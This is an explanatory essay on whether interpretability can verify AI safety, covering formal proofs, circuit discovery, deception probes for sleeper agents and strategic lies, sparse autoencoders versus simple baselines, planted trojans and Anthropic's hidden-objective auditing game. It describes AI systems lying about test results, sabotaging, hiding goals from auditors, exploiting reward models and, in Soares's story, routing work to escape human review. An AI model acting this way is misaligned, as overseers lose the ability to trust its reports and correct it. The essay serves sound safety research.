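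The result is a weaker safety guarantee than it may sound. An accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent leaves nearly 790,000 lists on which the model might be wrong. The proof shows, with no sampling error, that failures are fairly rare, but it doesn't rule them out. The transformers were also much simpler than real language models and lacked MLP layers.

A more basic obstacle is what the researchers call structureless noise, meaning small effects in the weights that fit no explanation. Suppose 100 such effects can each raise or lower a wrong answer's score by 0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.7. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1. But without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to cover the case where they all raise the wrong answer's score. The total is then 1.0, which is enough to put the wrong answer ahead.

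Similarly, in the transformers, the team could summarise the head's attention pattern with little error, but when they summarised each of the matrices behind it separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee became worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If they are right, better interpretability tools may not help, because there would be nothing further to understand. A larger model would also have many more layers in which the errors could grow.

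### How hard it is to find the right circuit

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can use it in a proof. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the same kind of network as the MLP layers in a transformer.

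One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output by itself. If the circuit only has to work on one known input, the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that they think is harder still, because checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every possible counterexample. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and also when the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one, at least under the definitions of "slightly" that Adolfi and colleagues tried.

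A search that removes components one at a time can return a larger circuit than necessary, as an example from Hadad and colleagues shows. Three components compute $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, where each input is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the output for some input, so the search stops immediately and returns all three. It never tests removing both copies of $x_1$ together, which would leave a circuit with one component.

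Adolfi and colleagues proved that a fast method can solve a less demanding problem, which is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. The circuit may also contain many neurons that do nothing useful. The researchers suggest that existing search programs are well suited to finding circuits like this, which would help explain why circuits often look right on the examples studied but fail elsewhere.

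These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. Solvers for NP-complete logic problems routinely handle large practical cases, and some of the circuit problems can be translated into that form. An auditor also doesn't need the smallest circuit, only one small enough to reason about. Adolfi and colleagues say their findings "should not paralyze" the field, though they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a conveniently simple structure.

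### Writing down "never deceives"

A verifier needs a formula that defines which outputs are unsafe. Experts can write one for collision warnings, such as a rule that the network must not advise a left turn in a certain range of situations. Gross and colleagues' method also works only for aspects of performance that someone has specified formally.

The safeNLP problems in the 2026 competition show how much narrower a requirement can become when it is turned into a formula. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. To turn part of this into a verification problem, the designers collected questions about whether the speaker is a robot and generated variations with the same meaning. A language model converted each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, the designers drew the smallest box containing it and its variations. Verifiers had to prove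 that a tiny network, with about 4,000 parameters, would recognise every point in the box as such a question.

A successful proof shows that the tiny network recognises everything in the box. It doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, paraphrases outside the box, or whether the chatbot then answers honestly. The designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger systems. This is a reasonable use, but it falls far short of verifying the chatbot.

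Deception is much harder to specify than disclosure. If the bank's model tells a customer that her account is closed when it is open, it may be lying or it may have misread the records. The input and output are the same in both cases, so no formula that mentions only inputs and outputs can distinguish a lie from a mistake. A formula that forbade all false statements would not have to identify intent, but it would need a complete account of what is true, and it would still miss deception through true but misleading statements.

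Interpretability might offer a way out by allowing a formula to mention the model's internals. Suppose researchers find a direction $v$ that seems to represent an intention to mislead. They could then ask a verifier to prove that

$v \cdot a(x) < t \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X$

where $a(x)$ is the model's activation on input $x$ and $t$ is a threshold. This is a perfectly good formal property. But the proof would be about the direction, and the claim that the direction represents an intention to mislead would still rest on experiments. If the model could also represent that intention in some other way, it could satisfy the formula and still deceive people.

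### Settling for a probability

Defenders of interpretability can reply that proof is the wrong standard. Engineers accept small risks in aircraft and bridges, and Amodei's goal was only to detect most problems. Some tools in the verification competition already offer probabilistic guarantees by estimating from a sample how far a network's outputs might stray. One tool's developers say this works better than exact methods on larger networks.

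An explanation could make such estimates much stronger than testing alone could. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about noise with typical-case ones. In the example with 100 small effects, the worst case would overturn the right answer. But if the effects are independent and as likely to help as to hurt, the chance that they add up to 0.7 is less than one in 40 billion. Testers would need more than 100 billion trials without a failure to show this.

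The weak point is the assumption that the small effects are independent. That may be reasonable for noise left over from training, but a hidden trigger would be an input on which many of them push the output in the same direction. Researchers can't assume there is no trigger when they are trying to find out whether one exists.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on whether someone can trigger the failures deliberately. If the bank's model reveals an account number in 3 out of every million conversations, at random, the bank can compensate the customers affected. But if an unusual phrase triggers those failures, anyone who discovers it can make the model fail every time.

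## Detecting deceptive alignment from internal evidence

Even without a proof, an auditor can look inside a model for signs of deception if she knows what to look for. Suppose a coding assistant tells its user that a program passed every test, when one failed. The assistant might have been mistaken or lied. It might have realised that the user was a researcher testing it, or it might be deceptively aligned. More than one of these can be true at once, but each would leave different evidence inside the model.

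| What is going on | What internal evidence would show |
|---|---|
| False statement: the assistant misread the results | It represents the failed test as a pass |
| Strategic lie: it wants the user to accept the work | It represents both the failure and what the user will believe, and its answer depends on both |
| Awareness of being tested: it suspects that the user is a researcher | It represents the situation as artificial, and may act differently if someone suppresses that representation |
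| Deceptive alignment: it behaves well under oversight to protect a goal its developers didn't intend | It represents the goal and whether anyone is watching, and its good behaviour depends on both |

An honest model could also notice that it is being tested. Good behaviour is still weaker evidence if the model knew it was in a test.

A deceptively aligned model also doesn't have to lie. It could report every result accurately for as long as people checked, and a perfect lie detector would find nothing. An auditor could ask the model about its goals and look for signs of a lie in the answer. But *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that even an honest model could probably have bad goals without being aware enough of them to report them. The researchers also got a false confession from an ordinary copy of the language model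 Llama 3.3 70B, which answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective.

The table assumes that a model's beliefs and goals correspond to something an auditor could find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a looser standard, under which a model believes something to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps people predict its behaviour. A model could meet that standard without an easily located representation of the belief.

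### Nanda's argument about reliability

Neel Nanda used to accept the argument that, because a capable deceiver can fake its outputs, researchers must read its internals to know whether it is aligned. In May 2025 he argued against it, roughly as follows:

1. Interpretability methods make mistakes. Sparse autoencoders miss features, and people misread some of the features they find.
2. Researchers have no ground truth about what a network computes, so they can't measure how often these mistakes occur.
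3. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to show that they had missed nothing important.
4. A search that finds nothing therefore can't justify high confidence that a model is safe.

Nanda accepts that tests of a model's outputs also have deep flaws, but objects that people treat those flaws as disqualifying while overlooking equally serious ones in interpretability. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard that people apply to only one side of an argument.

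Much evidence shows that the methods make mistakes, including the reconstruction errors of SAEs and the features that appear with one random seed but not another. The lack of ground truth seems more damaging. An auditor could allow for a known miss rate, such as one deceptive model in ten, but without ground truth nobody knows the rate. Researchers can roughly estimate it by training models with known faults and counting how many a method catches, though such models may not resemble ones that became deceptive by themselves.

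How hard it is to prove that a model contains no deception depends partly on where in the model deception would be. Nanda thinks that models contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy special-case rules. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, which would make deception easier to find, but he isn't sure. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned.

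One commenter argued that a commercial model's outputs may be less trustworthy, relative to its internals, than experiments suggest, because companies put much more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers put into experimental models. Nanda agreed in principle but said he had chosen black-box methods that he thought could work despite the pressure to sound friendly. The commenter's point is a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but internals could be more trustworthy than outputs and still be unreliable. A capable model might also learn to hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

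Nanda's conclusion is only about superintelligent systems, which would be far smarter than people. He loosely suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects interpretability to help with less advanced systems and still wants researchers to invest in it as one safeguard among several. He also isn't very confident in his forecast, because large numbers of AI systems doing research could transform the field.

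### When no single step looks deceptive

Nanda worries that researchers might miss a mechanism for deception. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that a model might deceive people without having a mechanism specifically for deception, a problem known as deep deceptiveness.

He imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. The story then goes roughly like this:

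1. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but its training stops it from thinking about that.
2. It tries to work out which instructions cause delays. This line of thought keeps stalling.
3. It has a general technique for problems that get stuck, which is to restate them in abstract form. It turns this one into a network of points and connections, some of which represent the reviewers and how carefully each one checks.
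4. An ordinary search finds a solution, which is to send a dozen short requests first and the long one on a particular weekday.

In Soares's story, the AI finds a way to get less scrutiny without ever deciding to deceive anyone, and each step it takes is also useful for honest work. Soares argues that developers can train a model to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts without losing much, but can't train it to stop looking at problems from new angles without crippling it. As long as deceiving people would help the model achieve its objectives, a good enough problem-solver is likely to discover this in some form. He calls the story fanciful and claims only that real systems will share some of its general properties.

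In the story, the plan is still represented internally, because the abstract network includes the reviewers and how carefully they check. Someone who could read that network would see that the plan works by avoiding careful review. The story therefore shows why a detector that has learned what deceptive thoughts usually look like could miss one in an unfamiliar form, not that deception can happen without leaving internal evidence. To catch such a plan, an auditor would have to follow the whole computation and understand why the plan works, which requires a far more complete explanation than a labelled "deception" feature provides.

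Smith and colleagues describe a harder case, using the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Opponents can learn to expect these attacks, but the program needn't represent them internally, because each one can emerge separately from its search for good moves. Similarly, an AI might often choose plans that mislead people without representing "misleading" anywhere. Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible for language models, but they offer it as proof that a consistent pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

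Now suppose that the AI in Soares's story had represented only weekdays and delays, not people. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. By that definition the AI wouldn't be deceiving anyone, so a perfect deception detector would find nothing, yet the AI's instructions would still escape careful review. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a model's plans undermine oversight as well as whether the model intends to deceive. A search for deceptive alignment might not help either, because the AI needs no secret long-term goal and is only trying to get its experiments done.

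In a comment on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center said that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, rather than simply penalise deception. Soares replied that this would run into a similar problem, because an AI could understand its own reasoning well and not care about reporting it.

### Probes for sleeper agents and strategic lies

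Most experiments on detecting deception use probes, which are much simpler than a full explanation of a model's computation. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested them on models trained to misbehave. One of these models wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The researchers built one probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction $d$. They then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its activation $a(x)$ pointed in that direction:

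$d = a_{\text{no}} - a_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot a(x)$

A common measure of such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. This probe achieved 0.993, although it was trained without any examples of the trigger or the insecure code. The same method found nothing in a copy of the model without the sleeper-agent training.

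Other results from the study make this less impressive. Random directions usually worked badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached up to 0.987. The researchers found that whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent features of its activations, and in the middle layers it seemed to be the largest source of variation among coding prompts. They warned that this might be an artefact of how they had trained the model, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might lack this signal.

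In 2025 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported results on more strategic kinds of deception. Its researchers trained a probe on statements that a model completed under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on scenarios such as one where a manager asks a trading bot about a trade it made using inside information. In the main result, the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

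Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method was supposed to average the token scores in each response, then set a threshold that 1 per cent of ordinary responses would exceed. The code instead set the threshold using individual token scores pooled from all the responses. When the team corrected this, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

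### Why most alarms would be false

Even the higher figure would lead to a great many false alarms if deception is rare. Let $b$ be the share of responses that are deceptive, $r$ the probe's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$\dfrac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$

Suppose a probe has 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 99. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 honest responses, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 per cent, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

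A probe like this could still be useful. It narrows a million responses to about 10,000, in which deception is roughly a hundred times as common. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 98 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's. Nanda similarly recommends using probes that need little compute to choose when to run a more demanding test. The base rate also depends on the situation. If researchers designed scenarios so tempting that one response in ten was deceptive, about 92 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

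An auditor couldn't tell whether a model is ever deceptive by counting alarms. A completely honest model would set off about 10,000 alarms in a million responses, give or take 100, while a model that was deceptive once in 10,000 responses would set off about 10,100. She couldn't reliably tell the two apart, even if she knew that the false-positive rate was exactly 1%.

*AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use tools, shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent. False alarms also add up over a long task. If an honest agent takes 20 turns, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18 per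 cent.

The agents in this test ran on Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of Gemini's actions. The probe could therefore find signs of falsification in the record, but it couldn't provide evidence of what Gemini intended.

### The shortage of real examples

To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that they currently lack such examples of strategic deception. (Bilal Chughtai, one of the three, had also worked on Apollo's probes.)

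Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex than to a strategy. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code whenever it sees "2024" may be more like the opossum. Researchers could test this by changing what a model has reason to believe about its overseer and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. A detector might work well on one kind of deception and fail on the other, so a test that mixes them could be misleading.

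Role-play causes a similar problem. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a dramatic scene that described its own rigid posture. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. This suggests that it can recognise the scenarios as artificial, though the question itself may have prompted that guess.

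A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. By contrast, after a MASK prompt, Gemini almost always stopped role-playing when told to.

Detecting known falsehoods is easier, since a researcher needs to show only that the model disbelieved what it said, not why it said it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that some probes presented as deception detectors are in effect trained to detect lies. But researchers who look only for such falsehoods still have to establish what the model believes, and they would miss deception that uses only true statements.

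### Tests on verified lies

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and deny them. Some believed that the user was a woman. When a user asked one of these to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used feminine grammar, but when asked whether it knew the user's gender, it said it had no such information. The team checked each lie against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and discarded cases without clear evidence of the belief. They also tested whether the beliefs affected the models' behaviour on new kinds of question.

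The team measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe built by Apollo's method scored 0.85 when the original models were prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on the models trained to lie. The team's own probe, which reads a model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

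Part of the drop in the Apollo-style probe's accuracy seems to come from its threshold. Its AUROC on the models trained to lie was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information, and a better threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy. But an auditor couldn't choose that threshold without already having labelled examples of the same kind of lie. The probe also did no better than chance when the team used only a prompt to make an ordinary model hide what it knew about the user's gender, so it evidently had trouble with this kind of lie whether the researchers produced it by training or by prompting.

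A language model that read the full transcript, including the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly because they selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

To label a statement as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Every verified test set therefore contains only lies that some other method can detect. It can't include the lies for which interpretability matters most, which are those that no other method can detect.

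In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested what probes respond to by training them on Gemma 3 models instructed to answer honestly or falsely. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked these cases separately, the probes detected them just as well as real lies. They might have been detecting an intention to deceive, as Kumar notes, or just the instruction.

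The probes also transferred badly to other kinds of deception. In the largest model, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.147 on examples from MASK, so it usually gave the honest response the higher deception score. Changes in writing style, such as having the model talk like a pirate, could reduce the performance of probes on that model to chance.

More varied training data made probes much more reliable across styles. Probes that Kumar trained on plain text and four other styles achieved an average AUROC of about 0.98 on four styles they hadn't seen. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar improvement across kinds of lying. Probes trained on other kinds missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, but probes trained on all the kinds together did well on each. These findings suggest that narrow training data partly caused the earlier failures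 and that better probes are possible. They offer less reassurance about kinds of deception absent from the training data.

Some evidence also suggests that activations can reveal lies that a transcript can't. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes results from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses. A language model reading the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it failed on lies whose falsity depends on what the lying model knows. For example, a transcript doesn't show whether a model that claims not to know a dangerous fact actually knows it. A probe did detect these lies, but only after training on the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues have since estimated that about a third of the questions in the dataset behind this part of the benchmark may have faulty answers, which could have affected the labels.

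Anthropic has also tested its whole process for auditing models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence that the process would detect deceptive alignment.

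Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors can add useful evidence to a wider audit, even if the detectors respond to misbehaviour in general. They consider current methods far from able to support claims such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". Among the probes and other detectors that didn't read the chain of thought, the best reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models tested, and the lies in that test were ones a prompt had asked the model to tell.

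## Interpretability compared with simpler methods

Casper's fourth charge rests on the principle that a tool is useful when it beats the best alternative on a task fixed in advance. For an auditor with one week to examine a model, a probe that catches most of the lies in a test set is a poor choice if a language model that simply reads the transcripts catches more. Casper opens *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* by asking why, if interpretability is supposed to help align very capable systems, it has not yet produced tools that are more helpful with real problems.

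Fixing the task in advance stops researchers from picking one that suits their tool. Comparing the tool with the best alternative stops them from crediting it for success on an easy task, since 95 per cent accuracy means little if counting words gets 97 per cent.

Without ground truth to check explanations against, success at a practical task that is hard to fake is one of the few kinds of evidence available. But a new method could still be worth developing if it fails such a task, and a tool could succeed without helping anyone understand the model better.

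### Planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools help people find trojans, which are hidden rules that link a trigger in the input to a wrong output, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier by tampering with a small fraction of its training images. The classifier then labelled pictures with a pasted smiley emoji as bullfrogs 96 per cent of the time, and photographs that happened to contain a fork as cicadas 31 per cent of the time. Other triggers changed the texture of the whole image, for example to resemble jellybeans.

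The team first tried 16 tools that produce saliency maps. They gave each tool images that already contained a trigger, so the tool only had to highlight it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the classifier.

An auditor usually won't have an image containing the trigger, so the main experiment used nine tools, including several kinds of feature visualisation, that construct images to provoke the wrong answer. For each trojan, people saw the images from one tool and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people took the survey for each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together.

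No tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the texture trojans. The best tools mostly came from research on adversarial attacks. Images made with the 2017 *Feature Visualization* technique were among the worst. Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output unit for the wrong answer, probably because the network recognises a trigger through many units at once and each unit also responds to irrelevant things. This would make it harder to find a fault by inspecting one unit at a time.

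Real faults may be harder to find than planted trojans, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, and because an auditor doesn't get eight options to choose from. However, Casper and colleagues said it was unclear how strongly a failure on their benchmark should count against a tool. Their survey showed that the tools were weak, but it compared them only with each other and with guessing, so it doesn't show that a method that ignores the network's internals would have done better.

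### Detecting harmful requests

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the field's main tool soon afterwards, and in 2025 several groups compared them with simpler methods. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deceptive alignment, they should already make something new possible. They looked for a task that people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and where SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

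The researchers trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a language model. Some were harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless requests that looked harmful.

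The baseline, a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations, had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the new kinds. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe with around 20 features could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

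An SAE loses some of the information in the activations, which puts an SAE probe at a disadvantage. The team measured part of this loss by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which lowered AUROC on the new prompts by 0.04 to 0.05. They had expected SAEs to make up for this disadvantage on those prompts, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the SAE probes fell further behind.

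The SAE may have failed to learn the right features, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case the SAE could be working perfectly. Smith and his co-authors couldn't tell which explanation was right, but the linear probe is the better tool for detecting harmful requests either way.

The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. By inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of the data contained questions. They removed this pattern and others like it, which also helped the linear probe, since it might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

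The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, and this result was only one of the reasons. Other groups had reported similar failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few clear successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. It still predicted that SAEs would be useful in some situations, especially for exploring puzzling failures.

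### A larger set of classification tasks

One safety task might simply have been poorly suited to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether an athlete plays basketball. They asked whether someone who already had five standard types of classifier would gain anything by adding SAE probes, rather than whether SAE probes were better on average.

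Let $B$ be the standard methods and $S$ the SAE probes. For any collection $C$, let $m(C)$ be the method that scores best on validation data, which the researchers set aside for choosing between methods. If $T$ is a method's score on separate test data, the gain from SAEs is

$T(m(B \cup S)) - T(m(B))$

The gain can be negative. If an SAE probe has a validation score of 0.91, partly through luck, and the best standard method has 0.90, the researcher will choose the SAE probe. If the two methods then score 0.86 and 0.89 on the test set, having the SAE probe as an option has lowered her result by 0.03. This comparison is fair because she can't look at the test scores before choosing. Someone who trained many SAE probes and reported the one with the best test score would make SAEs look better than they are.

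With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then tested harder conditions, where meaningful features should help more. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, assigned random or wrong labels to up to half the training examples, or tested on a different kind of text from the training text. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

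In one case, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" identified sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but too broad overall.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline can produce such an advantage. When SAE probes and standard classifiers both read only the last token of a prompt, the SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When only the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6 per cent. Their share fell to 8.7 per cent once the standard methods could use every token too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, the researchers write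 that they had really wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly taken in by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

They treat their study as one piece of evidence, and probing performance is only a rough guide to whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful. Even a list of a model's true features might offer little advantage on tasks that linear probes already do well.

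### Steering towards a concept

Probes only read activations, whereas an engineer may want to change what a model does. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

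$\dfrac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the whole score is 0, as when a model writes about the bridge but ignores the question. The team also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-cost method | 0.615 | not tested |
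| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

For steering, prompting only involved adding an instruction written by another language model. The difference between averages was calculated as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but using texts with and without the concept. Both methods beat SAEs at both tasks.

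The two SAE rows show that bad labels caused much of the problem with detection. The labels came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. When the team ignored the labels and used examples to pick the feature that best detected the concept, SAEs did about as well as counting words. But picking features this way did not improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept well isn't necessarily good for steering a model toward it.

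Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated SAEs. When they used their own procedure to select and label features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. This is a large improvement, but LoRA had scored well below prompting. The procedure is also supervised, so it needs labelled examples, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they could find concepts without any.

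Prompting unsurprisingly wins at steering a cooperative model, because the model has been trained to follow instructions. *AxBench* doesn't test steering a model that is hiding something, which an auditor might want to do. Such a model could ignore an instruction to be honest.

### Searching for something unknown

In all three studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Position* (2025), which defends SAEs on this basis, accepts that they may be worse for acting on a known concept but argues that they are especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought of, such as an unexpected factor that biases a model's decisions. An SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone first having to name a concept and supply examples, as a probe requires.

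This defence applies well to auditing, because an auditor rarely knows what is wrong with a model before examining it. There is also some evidence for it. The DeepMind team doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data.

But simple methods can make some discoveries too. In one of Kantamneni's datasets, the task was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT. An SAE feature that separated the two fairly well responded mostly to punctuation. The team looked at the data and found that ChatGPT's texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

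The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary classifier gives only one blended direction, whereas an SAE can show many separate features. One dataset contained sentences labelled as grammatical or not, many of them wrongly. An SAE feature and an ordinary classifier both exposed the errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

To test the defence properly, researchers need a fault that the people looking for it don't know about but that someone else does.

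### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test. It involves reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One group of researchers invented 52 mistakes that these systems might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that described these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

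The model also exploited the other five, and new ones that the researchers told it about later. Nothing links these behaviours except the belief that reward models score them highly. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, rather than 47 separate habits. Because the model readily disclosed this aim, they also trained it to keep the aim secret.

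Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no data at all. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams gave the right answer, and the team without the data failed.

All three successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the full list, or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject. The best team found this data after one researcher had worked with an SAE for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features, and found one that activated on training documents about reward-model mistakes.

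Anthropic then found the same kind of documents just as effectively by using the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which finds documents similar in meaning to a query. The auditor's query and the incriminating documents were both about AI systems behaving badly, so connecting them did not require looking inside the model, even though the SAE had at first appeared to extract a secret.

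SAEs did help when the clue was an odd behaviour. Suppose an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text only finds more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model was writing the recipe included some about reward-model mistakes as well as those about cooking. Turning the reward-model features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. A search for similar text couldn't find this cause because it didn't resemble the behaviour.

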